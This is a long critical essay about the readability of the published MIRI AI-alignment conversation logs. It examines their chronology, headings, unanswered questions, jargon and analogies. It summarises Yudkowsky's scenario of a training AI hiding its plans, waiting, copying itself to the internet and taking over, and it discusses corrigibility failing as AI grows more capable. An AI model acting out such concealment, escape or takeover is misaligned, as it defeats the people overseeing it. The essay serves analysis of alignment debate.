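One item in Tallinn's list is about how drastic the arrival of superintelligence would be. Under it he added, as a "not very important" point, that an AI might prefer to win slowly if that made winning more certain. Most of the discussion that follows grew out of this point. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would stay hidden until it was almost certain to succeed. Tallinn asked for a concrete account of how an AI in training would get to that stage, and Yudkowsky wrote a very long one. In it, an AI first plots openly, then learns to hide its plans and wait, may copy itself to the internet,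 and finally acts when it would gain nothing by waiting longer.

That exchange ran until 27 September. The log then jumps back to 18 September for Yudkowsky's comment on another phrase from the same item. Readers go through more than 4,000 words of comments, over 15 minutes of reading at average speed, before they reach the next item in Tallinn's list. That item is "exhibit A" for the view Tallinn had been describing, so readers need to remember that view to follow it.

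Comments work well in a Google Doc because they sit in the margin beside the words they are about, and you can read the document from top to bottom before opening any of them. In the log, everything is in one column, and a two-line correction has the same layout as an essay.

Bensinger's series page on LessWrong describes the conversations as chronological. The logs are in roughly chronological order, but the messages within a single log can be far from it, as Tallinn's document shows.

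Several logs also start with their latest material. The first opens with a preface Yudkowsky wrote on 6 November, placed above chat that began on 5 September. In it, he explains why he may look evasive in a conversation readers haven't read yet. The preface would have been more useful after the first session, when readers had something to compare it with. The log with Tallinn's document opens with a note Bensinger added on 23 November, recommending two pieces of background reading. The log by Yudkowsky and Christiano has a one-sentence comment from 22 November above chat from 14 September. The comment explains that Ngo had asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's article, which does help.

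### Headings that name a topic

Chat has no headings, so the editors had to add them. Those in the first log include "Requirements for science", "Capability dials" and "Brain functions and outcome pumps". They name the subject of the section that follows but not anyone's view of it.

Some section headings don't tell a newcomer what the section is about. The 8 September conversation starts under the heading "The Brazilian university anecdote", but nobody in that section mentions Brazil or a university. Yudkowsky refers to a story by the physicist Richard Feynman about students who had learned the theory of polarised light but didn't realise that it applied to sunlight reflected off water. Readers can connect the heading to this story only if they already know that Feynman was teaching in Brazil. Yudkowsky uses the story to explain why he finds it so hard to teach people to recognise "consequentialism",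 the section's main subject.

The heading "Chess and Evergrande", in the log of 20 and 21 September, has the same problem. Evergrande was a Chinese property company whose debts were unsettling stock markets that week. Yudkowsky argued that even investors with a lot of money at stake react late and suddenly to news, so he saw no reason to expect the economic effects of AI to arrive early and smoothly. A heading that stated this would have helped readers find one of his main arguments against Christiano. One heading in the takeoff log is a claim, "Slower takeoff means faster progress", but it comes from Christiano's article.

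Headings also make the conversation look tidier than it was. Christiano's message at 14:25 about the falling cost of training image-recognition systems appears under "Brain size and evolutionary history", but it belongs to the previous section's discussion of software and hardware. That discussion was still going when Cotra asked her question about chimps.

This matters more in a long text than in a short one. People rarely read a 14-hour reference work from start to finish, and they don't mind its length if they can find the part they want. Brysbaert found no evidence that readers have different speeds for different purposes, except when they scan a text for particular words, which is a different activity from reading it. He cites an earlier researcher, Ronald Carver, who put scanning at about 650 words a minute. At that speed you could scan the whole series in about five hours, but you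 would have to know which words to look for.

MIRI's index page helps readers find specific passages in some of the logs. For the log on AI capability gains, it directs readers to section 5.4 for Yudkowsky's prediction that governments won't prepare for AI or coordinate competently. For the log of 20 and 21 September, it lists only topics, such as "styles of forecasting".

Yet that log contains a short statement of what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about, under the heading "Requirements for FOOM". "FOOM" is the speakers' word for an AI improving itself very rapidly into a superintelligence. An AI below a certain level of ability would never manage this on its own, however long it ran. At 14:06, Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expects the time needed to drop from infinity to something quite short just above that level, while Christiano expects it to drop to something long and then keep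 shrinking. Christiano replied that this was "probably the main important disagreement".

Cotra's message doesn't contain the word "crux", so a reader who searched the log for it would miss her message. They would instead find Yudkowsky's message from half an hour later, where he suspected that the discussion was getting off Christiano's crux, and another from an hour after that, where he was "again feeling confused about cruxes".

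## Questions that did not get the expected answer

One reader who gave up on the first log left a comment explaining why. The commenter went through Ngo and Yudkowsky's session of 5 September and picked out four places where Ngo asks or proposes something and Yudkowsky neither agrees nor disagrees. In plain words, these are the four:

| Time | What Ngo wrote | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 11:22 | Could people build AIs that understand the world better than humans but are much less "agentic", and is this a crux? | Yudkowsky would have learned "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" if some problems turned out not to be about search |
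| 12:08 | Let's look at what doing science and taking over the world have in common | He hasn't had much luck explaining that to people |
| 12:16 | Human goals come from evolved emotions and rewards; without them we would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns | If pattern recognition alone were enough for a pivotal act, that would at once become the main line of research |
| 12:25 | A restatement of Yudkowsky's argument | Much of his concern is about what happens first, not about what is possible in principle |

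The commenter asked Yudkowsky to use phrases like "yes", "no" and "I mostly agree". Each time, Yudkowsky was answering the message printed directly above his own, so crossed messages can't explain these cases.

### "Is this a crux for you?"

Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky would change his conclusion if such AIs turned out to be possible, and immediately added that "agentic" was "quite underspecified". Yudkowsky's reply starts from his view that solving hard problems means searching for high-scoring results. Being shown otherwise would contradict his current model of how intelligence works.

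Another commenter read this as "Yes, in the following sense" and preferred it to a plain yes, arguing that it was unclear what "agentic" meant and what being a crux meant here. The first commenter replied that nobody was asking for one-word answers, and that people can say yes and then explain, or at least show which way they are leaning.

The defender was right about "agentic", as the rest of their exchange with the first commenter shows. The defender counted an AI as agentic if it models the physical world and can search for policies that make complicated outcomes more or less likely. The first commenter meant an AI that also tries to get its plans carried out, for example by lying to the analyst listening to it. These two readers would have understood a plain "yes" from Yudkowsky differently.

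But his answer may not have been yes. He said that his model of intelligence would change, which doesn't quite mean that he would change his mind about the danger. Later in the session he allowed that a superhuman theorem-prover with no agency might be much easier to build. At 13:29 he considered an AI that only looks over data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran. He agreed that this would be a real reduction in danger, but he couldn't see any pivotal act that this ability would be enough for, and asked, "so is that question much of a crux?"

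Yudkowsky's full answer seems to be that a non-agentic AI with a better general understanding of the world than ours would overturn his model, while a narrow one would neither overturn it nor save the world. Readers have to assemble this answer from messages two hours apart, so the first commenter had good reason to ask for a sign of which way he was leaning.

The list of four also leaves out a stretch in which he gave such signs. Between 11:50 and 11:51 he answered three of Ngo's points with "I agree", "This seems indisputable" and "I continue to nod". In his next two messages he separated what he accepted in Ngo's argument from what he didn't. The three points he accepted outright were small, such as the fact that humans evolved in places where they had to run around surviving all day. He was less direct when much of the dispute depended on the question.

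### Whether it is possible and whether it would help

Yudkowsky's reply at 12:17 about pattern recognition annoyed the commenter most, because it brought up pivotal acts again. The commenter wanted him to set the term aside and explain why intelligence would bring an urge to act in the real world.

The defender thought the term "pivotal act" was useful because it sets the level of ability that matters. People can mostly ignore the problem if AIs become agentic only far above the level a pivotal act requires, but not if they become agentic below it.

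This makes the reply relevant, but it still answers a different question. Ngo had proposed something about how minds work, and Yudkowsky told him what would follow for saving the world if it were enough. He had done the same at 11:34, when Ngo asked about AIs that do mathematics. He first said how interested he would be in a pivotal act that needed only theorems, and explained what his model rules out ("very very little") in the next paragraph. By 13:46 he had noticed the pattern himself. He sensed that the discussion kept returning to what people would do with an AI weakened in this way, and added that if a rock could save the world, "I can build you a very safe rock".

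Ngo was asking what kinds of AI can exist, while Yudkowsky was asking whether any of them would be useful. Both questions are reasonable, and Ngo needed an answer to the second too. But a reader waiting for an answer to the first will think Yudkowsky is dodging it.

### The restatement

The complaint about 12:25 is the weakest of the four. Ngo had summarized Yudkowsky as arguing that mathematics, alignment research and taking over the world have something basic in common, and that AIs built with methods like today's will need goal-oriented reasoning to be very good at any of them. In Ngo's summary, AIs could beat humans at some of these tasks without such reasoning, but people overestimate the extent to which this is possible.

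Yudkowsky replied that he was mostly concerned with what happens first, which was a correction to the word "possible". Ngo took it that way and within a minute offered to write "plausible for ML [machine learning] techniques" instead. At 12:28 Yudkowsky gave his own version, saying that likely successors of today's systems, if they become superhuman enough at some task, are extremely liable to generalise to taking over the world. He added that the speed depends on the task. It would probably be slower for proving theorems, and he expected more trouble from anything profitable or capable of saving the world.

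Three minutes after his summary, Ngo had a correction and a fuller statement to compare it with. Yudkowsky never wrote that the rest of the summary was right, so readers have to infer this from his silence. Ngo was probably better able to infer it than they are. The commenter conceded that Ngo seemed to follow Yudkowsky better than the commenter had.

### Yudkowsky's own explanation

After rereading the log, Yudkowsky wrote in a preface added in November that his side of the early conversation "looks evasive or like point-missing". He had come with guesses about Ngo's main sticking point and things to say about them, while Ngo had come with questions. He thought it would have looked better if both had started by stating their positions "without question marks", or if he had kept to answering Ngo's questions. He considered this a minor hiccup and believed that he often did answer the questions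 later.

Yudkowsky's guess about Ngo proved wrong almost immediately. At 11:04 Yudkowsky explained that people who find alignment fairly easy tend to have a particular procedure in mind and to miss that one of its steps is hard, so he might look for that step. Ngo replied that he had no such procedure and thought the problem's difficulty could fall anywhere in a broad range. Yet at 11:27 Yudkowsky was again describing people who ask for an AI that does one thing but not another because they don't see what the two have in common.

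In the closing discussion of the series, a commenter whom others address as Vaniver described a habit of Yudkowsky's and had mixed feelings about it. Vaniver thought that Yudkowsky matches what someone says to a pattern he knows, then replies to the reasoning he associates with that pattern, which is only sometimes the other person's reasoning.

Starting with a statement doesn't seem to have been enough to fix this. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's next log, Ngo starts by claiming that Yudkowsky's early writings on recursive self-improvement had the wrong focus. Rice still complained that Ngo withheld his views in this log. Ngo's claim was about Yudkowsky's writings, and readers still didn't know what Ngo himself expected to happen.

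Some forms of question did get straight answers. In the October log with Yudkowsky, Ngo numbered his questions and first asked how strongly GPT-3's shallow memorising of patterns counted in favour of Christiano's view. Yudkowsky began his answer with the number 1 and called the memorising some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. On 21 September, Cotra asked Yudkowsky what he thought was wrong with Christiano's forecasting and offered possible answers, and he picked one.

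On 14 September, Yudkowsky himself asked Christiano a long yes-or-no question, ending in "y/n?", about whether the AI that ends the world has to be a plain example of technology already earning trillions of dollars. Christiano replied that he agreed, for some ways of making "a plain and obvious example" precise. The commenter under the first log had wanted this kind of answer, a yes followed by the difficulty with it.

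### Tallinn's questions

A LessWrong reviewer saw another kind of mismatch in Tallinn and Yudkowsky's log. The reviewer reports that Tallinn often asks something, Yudkowsky replies at length, and Tallinn then says he was asking a different question. The reviewer gives no example, so "often" is hard to check. The reviewer is otherwise fairly warm about the exchange, calling it a fascinating look at how insiders talk and noting that everyone in it is constantly trying to model everyone else.

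Tallinn's habit of objecting helps readers. When he says that he meant something else, they can see that the long answer did not address his question and can look for what he was really asking. Ngo usually just asks his next question, so readers have to guess whether the last answer satisfied him.

Yudkowsky and Tallinn also checked each other's wording. In the Tallinn log, Yudkowsky had separated two events in an AI's rise that might happen at nearly the same time, and Tallinn suggested calling them "the edge" and "the fall". Yudkowsky asked whether the fall was what happens once you go over the edge, and proposed "a slide" for a path that might or might not reach it. These were comments on a document, so Yudkowsky's question came nearly six hours after Tallinn's suggestion. In live chat, Ngo had offered his corrected wording within a minute.

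### What AlphaGo was evidence for

The dispute about AlphaGo spanned several logs. It began on 14 September, when Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Christiano's article on takeoff. Yudkowsky had written that people taken in by such essays are the same people who get "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Christiano objected that anyone who says this must be making some kind of prediction himself.

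Yudkowsky replied that Codex, OpenAI's new program for writing code, had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level, and that he expected its abilities to jump over the coming years. He asked what Christiano predicted differently. Christiano responded by asking why Codex counted as high-level at all, since it was still not useful. The conversation had moved to Codex without an answer to Christiano's point about AlphaGo.

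A week later, in a discussion with colleagues, Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, was about five years ahead of its nearest competition at Go. He measured progress in stones, the handicap that Go players use to even out a game. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had chosen this measure afterwards to make progress look predictable. Christiano explained that by a stone he meant a fixed difference in Elo, the usual rating for players, and recalculated. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate, so he calculated that AlphaZero was 11 years ahead of schedule. After some adjustments he settled on about 10, and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

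His estimate had doubled in Yudkowsky's favour, but neither man changed his view of takeoff, so their disagreement was probably not about the size of the jump.

That afternoon Yudkowsky said that anyone can now tell a story in which AlphaGo was normal and predictable, but he didn't remember researchers announcing a year beforehand that they were about to beat the professionals. He was talking about what people had expected, while Christiano had been measuring how far a program stood above a trend line. A program can be close to the line and still surprise nearly everyone if few people were following the trend. Christiano replied that he might not understand how the example worked as evidence, "for what over what". Yudkowsky answered with an example from evolution instead of Go, saying that five million years ago someone who expected smooth progress would have dismissed the idea of brains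 overtaking evolution.

They then discovered that they had partly been discussing different programs. Yudkowsky said that the first AlphaGo had been a bigger shock than its successor, AlphaGo Zero, and Christiano apologised for lumping them together. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was on record, at the time, as expecting AlphaGo to win because it was on trend. If so, Yudkowsky said, he would conclude that AI was more regular and predictable than he had found it. This was the clearest statement from either of them about what could be concluded from AlphaGo, and it came a week into the argument. Christiano went to search his old LessWrong comments.

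In the comments under the published logs, Yudkowsky said that the people he thought AlphaGo had surprised were those who held Hanson's view, which he called "another gradualist viewpoint". He couldn't see why this meant he should have a bet ready against Christiano. Christiano had understandably taken the remark about AlphaGo personally, since Yudkowsky first made it while criticising Christiano's article.

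### Looking for a bet

A bet would have shown readers where Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed, and they spent much of 14 September looking for one. Christiano expected Codex's income to start below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky thought he might be talked into betting on "literally anything else but that". But neither would have been surprised if Codex had stagnated, and they didn't know how to score an income that was merely "jumpier".

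They also considered betting on whether world output would grow by 10 percent in a single year before the world ended. Christiano thought this very likely, and Yudkowsky was willing to count it as a sign that Christiano was right. But Yudkowsky couldn't win the bet until the world ended. Shortly after midnight, Christiano suggested not fixing a bet until Yudkowsky had some way to come out ahead, and they stopped for the night.

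More careful questions wouldn't have removed this obstacle. Yudkowsky said early in the conversation that his more confident claims are about what happens after AI has left "the metaphorical atmosphere", meaning the turbulent early stage. Before that, his view allows for many outcomes. Christiano accepted that their crux might have no consequences anyone could observe beforehand, but said that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't claim credit for a worldview that makes great predictions.

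Christiano and Yudkowsky got further in the LessWrong comments, where they compared romantic chatbots with self-driving cars. Christiano said he would be "pretty surprised" if the chatbots passed $1 billion a year in revenue before the cars passed $10 billion. Yudkowsky had the impression that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before "AI freedom-of-the-road". Christiano didn't know what that phrase meant and asked whether it was more ambitious than self-driving taxis. Yudkowsky thought they were still only drawing pictures of the future, but he considered having pictures at all "a lot of progress".

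The argument about what Christiano's view rules out resumed in his last log with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from very little play. He wrote that the report, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to present-day AI. He had opened the same log with "an iota of evidence" on Christiano's side. But as with AlphaGo, Yudkowsky was the one deciding what Christiano's view ruled out. To check his claim, a reader has to know that view well enough to tell whether it ruled out EfficientZero's reported result.

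### Speaking from a mainline

MIRI listed Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah as interested in taking questions in the closing discussion. Vaniver started a thread there about why the speakers kept misunderstanding each other. He asked why Yudkowsky seems to speak from his mainline, the future he most expects, while other people often say things that are merely "not absurd". He pointed to an exchange in which Yudkowsky had apparently said what he expected and Ngo had answered with something more hopeful, as if to balance him.

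Shah rejected the contrast. When he says "maybe X happens", he means that he assigns real probability to X. That is his whole belief, and he doesn't privately expect some other future.

A reply, probably by Soares, tried to explain the critics' worry. People who describe the future one property at a time can lose track of which properties are incompatible, like someone who claims to be picturing a number that is both even and odd. They can avoid this by describing at least one complete example, but according to the reply, almost nobody who is hopeful about AGI visibly tries to do so.

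Vaniver and Shah then worked through the arithmetic. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so someone who treats the two properties as independent and multiplies will conclude that a quarter of numbers are both, when in fact none are. Vaniver took this to show that people who combine properties freely are too optimistic about finding a solution.

Shah answered with an example of the opposite. Half of all numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by four. Multiplying these gives 12.5 percent for numbers that are both, but the right answer is 25 percent because every multiple of four is even. He thought people had made the same mistake about OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota. They had listed many abilities it would need and thought it very unlikely that one algorithm would show them all, but the abilities turned out to occur together easily.

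This dispute helps explain the first log. On 5 September, Ngo warned that if they discussed the politics of pivotal acts, he would mostly be saying "well we can't rule out that X happens", and he offered to change the subject. On Shah's account, such a sentence is a complete contribution, but someone who wants to see a whole future with X in it will find it very incomplete and naturally ask for the rest. Each speaker can then feel that the other has ignored him.

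Temperament doesn't fully explain the difference. Another commenter noticed that the roles seem to reverse when Yudkowsky talks to Christiano about the next decade, with Christiano offering specific forecasts and Yudkowsky saying what his model doesn't rule out. Vaniver thought the two cases were different, because Yudkowsky seems to be saying that he has no special knowledge about the next decade.

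Vaniver and Shah resolved some of their disagreement when Vaniver explained that by "mainline" he meant the possibility with the most weight, even though that weight can be well below 50 percent. Shah replied that he had sometimes been speaking from his mainline in that sense, and that otherwise he had nearly always been describing one of his ten most likely futures. They still disagreed about whether reasoning like Shah's leads to too much optimism.

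### Misunderstanding or disagreement

The speakers often admitted that they couldn't restate each other's views. On 14 September Christiano wrote that he didn't think he understood Yudkowsky's view that well, and 12 minutes later Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't know what Christiano's viewpoint was. On 5 September, when Ngo asked Yudkowsky to summarize Ngo's position, Yudkowsky doubted he could do so without making a straw man of it. He couldn't see why Ngo thought proving theorems would tell them much about alignment research.

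Some of this was ordinary misunderstanding, which the speakers could clear up quickly. Ngo explained within two minutes that he had been thinking of scientific problems in general, with alignment as a particularly hard one, and had started with theorems because they were a clearer case. This revealed a disagreement behind the misunderstanding. Yudkowsky replied that alignment is nothing like a particularly hard scientific problem, and that this was "maybe" the real crux.

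On 21 September Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that some birds are clever although their brains are small and use little energy, but they drew opposite conclusions from this. Christiano thought it reduced Yudkowsky's position to absurdity, and Yudkowsky answered that he had thought it did the same to Christiano's. They had different theories about what makes a brain intelligent, and the birds were consistent with both. Half an hour later Cotra observed that both men seemed to believe that evolution and the history of technology supported their own view.

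Ngo came to a similar conclusion about his own conversations with Yudkowsky. He thought their different attitudes towards very general abstractions had limited what they could achieve by arguing about AI itself, and that more debate would probably run into the same differences. He suggested that people should instead try to understand Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to rederive his conclusions, and then look for new ways to explain them.

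## Unexplained terms and intuitions that were not spelled out

Readers who said the logs left things unexplained had two different problems. Some didn't know what a word meant, which an editor could have fixed with a note. Others needed an explanation that Yudkowsky himself said he didn't know how to give. The two problems are easy to confuse, partly because the idea he found hardest to explain also has a misleading name.

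### Pivotal, agentic, consequentialist

"Pivotal act" first appears at 11:09 on 5 September, nine minutes into the first session between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky doesn't define it, but it comes at the end of three paragraphs on why somebody has to use an early AGI to stop all the others, and a careful reader can work out the meaning from them. Ngo uses the term himself five minutes later.

Yudkowsky and Ngo didn't use "pivotal" in quite the same way. For Yudkowsky, an act was pivotal only if it prevented the destruction of the world. Ngo treated it more as a matter of degree. On 8 September he mentioned two political possibilities: monitoring all AGI projects closely enough for the United States and China to work together, and producing arguments or demonstrations alarming enough to make leaders hold AI back. He correctly predicted that Yudkowsky would find these not "pivotal enough".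 Yudkowsky thought that governments would never accept monitoring strict enough to work. He also thought that such compelling arguments would amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst task to try to align an AI for.

The meaning of "pivotal act" was still unsettled after the last log. In the closing question thread, a reader asked whether pivotal acts were the actual plan or shorthand for a dangerous level of ability. One person replied that Yudkowsky means them literally. Another, probably Shah, described a future in which someone finds a cheap way to align AI, everyone adopts it and regulators deal with the stragglers. He expected Yudkowsky to call that a pivotal act too, and to add that nobody will find such a method in time.

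Ngo introduced the word "agentic" shortly after 11:20 in the same session and suggested that they might look into its meaning first, but they didn't. At 11:45 Yudkowsky said that where Ngo would say that GPT-3 was not agentic, he would say that its training had not come across "sufficiently deep problem-solving patterns", a phrase that needed explaining just as much. Ngo's own definition, "large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long timeframes", came three days later in his written summary. This definition, further down the same page, might have helped the two commenters who argued over Yudkowsky's answer.

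Yudkowsky would rather have avoided the word "agent", because he worried that people imagine a "bone-deep difference of agentiness", something like personhood, between a safe planner and a dangerous one. When Shah summarised him in November as saying that a plan can be dangerous even if no "agent" wanted its goal, he found the phrase confused. He wrote in the log by Shah and Yudkowsky that he would tell anyone stuck on the word to "taboo the word 'agent'", a LessWrong expression for continuing a discussion without a troublesome word. Ngo was using agency to distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones, while Yudkowsky thought the concept distracted people from the danger.

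"Consequentialism" was the most confusing term. Yudkowsky at first avoided his usual vocabulary. At 11:27 on 5 September he described a search for inputs that produce high-scoring results, and explained that he was "dancing around" his normal terms because they had confused people. The word enters the conversation at 14:22, ten minutes after Ngo brought up deontology, when Yudkowsky challenges him to explain why, if deontology works as well as consequentialism, a rule book is so much clumsier than a hunter-gatherer. In ethics, deontology is the view that right action means following certain rules, and its usual opponent is the theory called consequentialism. Readers therefore first see the word in a contrast likely to suggest the ethical theory, which is not what Yudkowsky meant, and the editors' heading above the passage pairs the same two terms.

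The phrase about searching paths through time, which MIRI later quoted as an explanation, comes from the second day of Ngo and Yudkowsky's talks. Yudkowsky wrote it while asking what Ngo meant by "epistemic".

By then Ngo and Yudkowsky were also using "consequentialist" to mean different things. Ngo imagined an AI that works out plans for hypothetical situations, and said it reasons in a consequentialist way "without itself being a consequentialist". Yudkowsky replied that the work is consequentialist, whatever system does it. In his notes of 12 September, Soares wrote "Eliezer!consequentialist", borrowing a convention that fan-fiction writers use to mark one version of a character.

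On the EA Forum, a reader asked what "consequentialist" meant in this context. Someone answered that it meant reasoning from ends to means, or choosing policies by their predicted results. According to the same thread, the name comes from the moral theory that people should base their actions on consequences, and a consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense is something that does so. This explanation was short enough to include at the top of the log.

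One reader on LessWrong found the term "consequentialist" ambiguous. Soares had written of plans that "funnel" history into a narrow band of outcomes. The reader pointed out that history happens only once, so the possibilities being narrowed must exist in somebody's model, and asked whose. The model might be ours, if we see that many things could have happened and that the system reliably brought about one of them. In that case, behaviour makes something a consequentialist. Or it might be the system's own, if the system considers options, evaluates them and picks one. The definition is then about internal structure. After some replies, the reader proposed calling things defined by behaviour "outcome pumps" and things defined by structure "consequentialists".

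Yudkowsky asked the reader to forget about consequentialists in that sense and to think only about powerful outcome pumps. "Understand the work before understanding the engines," he wrote. This defines "consequentialist" by behaviour, more clearly than he does anywhere in the first log. A glossary entry still couldn't have ended the argument with Ngo, because Ngo was asking about the engines, and whether some ways of doing the work are safer than others.

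Readers also cannot judge a term's importance from how often it comes up. When Ngo summarised consequentialism as "the core concept" people have trouble grasping, Yudkowsky changed this to "a concept, which some people have had trouble grasping". He explained that he had hardly talked about consequentialism until people started arguing with him.

### Familiar words, capital letters and old examples

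Ordinary words caused misunderstandings too. In their October log, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether AI would be better at science than a "village idiot" before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky guessed that it would not, and Ngo called this a strong prediction. Three minutes later Yudkowsky wrote, "I wonder if we're visualizing different village idiots". He had pictured someone with particular mental gears missing, and thought Ngo might want something like *Homo erectus* with language. Ngo said he would be happy with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence, which Yudkowsky called "super high". Readers then had to go back and check what the prediction was about.

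In Shah and Yudkowsky's log, confusion over the word "corrigibility" lasted about half an hour. At 18:15 Yudkowsky says he expects an AI's corrigibility to fail as it becomes more powerful, and Shah disputes this. At 18:47 Shah explains that he means a way of specifying how an AI should find out what to aim for, without specifying the outcomes. He adds that he and his colleagues used to distinguish "corrigibility_MIRI" from "corrigibility_Paul", the second named after Christiano, but that he has fallen out of the habit. Yudkowsky, who says he invented the concept and chose the name, answers that he meant whatever would keep a system from wanting to kill you after you had built it slightly wrong. Shah apologises and suggests going back to an earlier point.

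An editor could have put that distinction at the start of the passage, though only because the speakers had eventually discovered it.

A newcomer can't tell by looking at Yudkowsky's capitalised phrases which are only jokes or nicknames and which refer to earlier work. A LessWrong reviewer of his log with Tallinn took phrases such as "Doomed Phase", "Terminal Phase" and "Law of Surprisingly Undignified Failure" for parts of a larger framework. "Stack More Layers" is a nickname for making neural networks bigger without changing the design, as readers of the first log can gather two hours after the phrase first appears. "CEV", which Shah and Soares use freely in the last log, does refer to earlier work. It stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

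The examples have also aged. In the logs, GPT-4 is a future system, and "GPT-6", now the name of a family of OpenAI models, stands for an imagined "true AGI". In October, Yudkowsky told Ngo that "Go has fallen and Math has not", but AI has since made the dramatic progress in mathematics that Ngo had asked about as a hypothetical. New readers have to remember which systems the speakers had seen and which they were imagining.

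### The deep patterns

Notes can't do as much for the intuition behind "deep problem-solving patterns", which Ngo kept asking about on 5 September, although the claim itself is fairly easy to state. Hard problems are hard because they contain many smaller problems. Yudkowsky expects training to find a set of overlapping ways of thinking that work on all of these before it finds a separate trick for each. Because these ways of thinking are general, they also work on problems outside the training. People design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", and prove theorems using abilities that their ancestors needed for chipping handaxes and dealing with one another. On this view, an AI that gets good enough at research in this way will have much of what it needs to take over the world.

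Yudkowsky thinks GPT-3 is different, because it works by combining an enormous number of memorised shallow patterns.

Yudkowsky didn't describe the patterns in that session. Ngo asked him to, or proposed discussing the subject, five times between 12:08 and 14:28. At 13:03 Yudkowsky offered to "try briefly and see what happens", but they moved on to another of Ngo's questions instead.

He gave several reasons during the talks, one of which was past failure. Soon after midday he counted this among the things that "defeat my abilities as an explainer". Two hours later he said that people might need homework exercises to recognise the same structure in many places, and that he had not worked out what the exercises should be.

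Yudkowsky was also reluctant to explain these intuitions in chat because he had already been working with Cotra on a way to convey them, and knew how much ground he would have to cover again. He didn't want to send Ngo to that material either, because then the conversation wouldn't make sense to other people. As a result, readers of the first session got neither the explanation nor a link to it.

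Secrecy was a third reason. Yudkowsky has ideas about how one might build AGI. In his October log with Ngo and in other exchanges on science, he explained that publishing such a theory does the world a disservice if it is true, and that an argument based on it is unsound if it is false. Readers can easily mistake an argument he was withholding for one he couldn't put into words.

On 8 September Yudkowsky tried again, by describing what it is like to lack the idea. He said some children see that 1 + 2 equals 2 + 1 and understand at once that the order never matters, while others have to see it with apples and then again with money. Seeing consequentialism everywhere is a similar talent, he said, and he happens to have it. He had still needed three examples himself: human intelligence, evolution, and an unpublished time-travel story he had written. In the story, events had to form a consistent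 time loop, and the inventors of the time machine died because they would have interfered. He later told people to think of a dangerous AI as a malfunctioning time machine, but he didn't think they understood the idea.

Yet Yudkowsky did come up with a usable exercise that afternoon, at 13:18 in the log. It starts with an AI that only makes plans for hypothetical situations, which seems safe. If the AI is then given the real world as its hypothetical situation, it becomes very dangerous even though nothing inside it has changed, so its safety can't have come from an inner indifference to reality. Ngo answered, "I think we're getting closer to the same page now." Soares added that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a difference but said that a single line of code could remove it.

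By the end of the day Ngo felt he had a much better outline of Yudkowsky's views on consequentialism, "if not the actual details and texture". So Yudkowsky could put some of the intuition into words, though he needed about four hours and a patient listener to do it.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky's best-known attempt to convey the deep patterns is an analogy with red and blue cars. A system trained to drive only red cars will also be able to drive blue ones with little or no alteration, because colour doesn't affect driving. You might be able to train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but you can't expect it to be unable to. Driving a red car stands for useful work, such as science, and driving a blue car stands for dangerous work.

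He returned to the analogy that afternoon to answer an objection. An AI may never have driven a blue car, and may not need to in order to drive a red one, but its abilities will still be close to blue-car driving if anything ever directs them that way. On 8 September he added that it is possible in principle to build a driver that can't drive blue cars, but the first driver that training produces is unlikely to be like that.

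The car analogy conveys that leaving a skill out of the training doesn't guarantee that the system lacks it, and that being unable to do something is different from being unwilling. But it works only because everyone knows that a car's colour has nothing to do with driving it. Nobody knows whether the differences between doing research and taking over the world matter as little, and Ngo doubted that they do. He pointed out that a chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods, and that a mathematician seems to need these less. He also imagined an AI that does excellent experiments for a few days and then forgets what it was doing, as GPT-3 did in long texts. If he is right, the two tasks are more like driving a car and driving a lorry, where only some of the skill carries over. Yudkowsky's examples from human evolution support his view, but the car analogy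 adds no evidence for it.

Shah later used the car analogy against Yudkowsky. In their log, they discussed training an AI to behave well in situations where it is too weak to do harm. Yudkowsky objected that the situations that matter would be completely unlike the training. Shah replied that Yudkowsky would rightly reject this argument if it were about cars, because nobody could make a robot bad at driving red cars by training it only on blue ones. If skill carries over to new situations, good behaviour might too.

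Yudkowsky answered that he expects the ability will carry over and the corrigibility will fail. Shah said he didn't see why Yudkowsky expected this so strongly. Yudkowsky referred him to the part of the conversation with Ngo that dealt with it, then asked whether he was remembering correctly that it existed. It does exist, and the clearest part is Soares's comparison of a plan to a laser. The disagreement depends on this difference between ability and good behaviour, which the car analogy doesn't cover.

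### Insights that need a certain kind of life

Since he couldn't convey the details, Yudkowsky sometimes argued about how they would change people's views. On 5 September he told Ngo that someone who doesn't know how minds prove theorems will predictably imagine mental abilities as more separate than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance of the mechanisms can also make people lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any thinking being can both see and hear. That was a large concession, since it leaves no general rule about which way ignorance misleads people.

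Yudkowsky made a similar argument in October. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI will need by comparing it with the human brain. Yudkowsky thought that learning anything specific about how AGI works would make this comparison look worse, and that people should be able to see this in advance. He worried that they might need "some life experience with actual discoveries" to feel the force of this. Ngo said the argument confused him and gave a counterexample. He had once thought that humanity's sudden rise made a sudden rise of AI likely. After learning more about the human case, he decided that a sharp shift in culture had caused part of humanity's rise, and he moved away from Yudkowsky's view. Soares asked Yudkowsky to clarify the claim or back down. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know how to make the argument for exactly what Ngo cared about.

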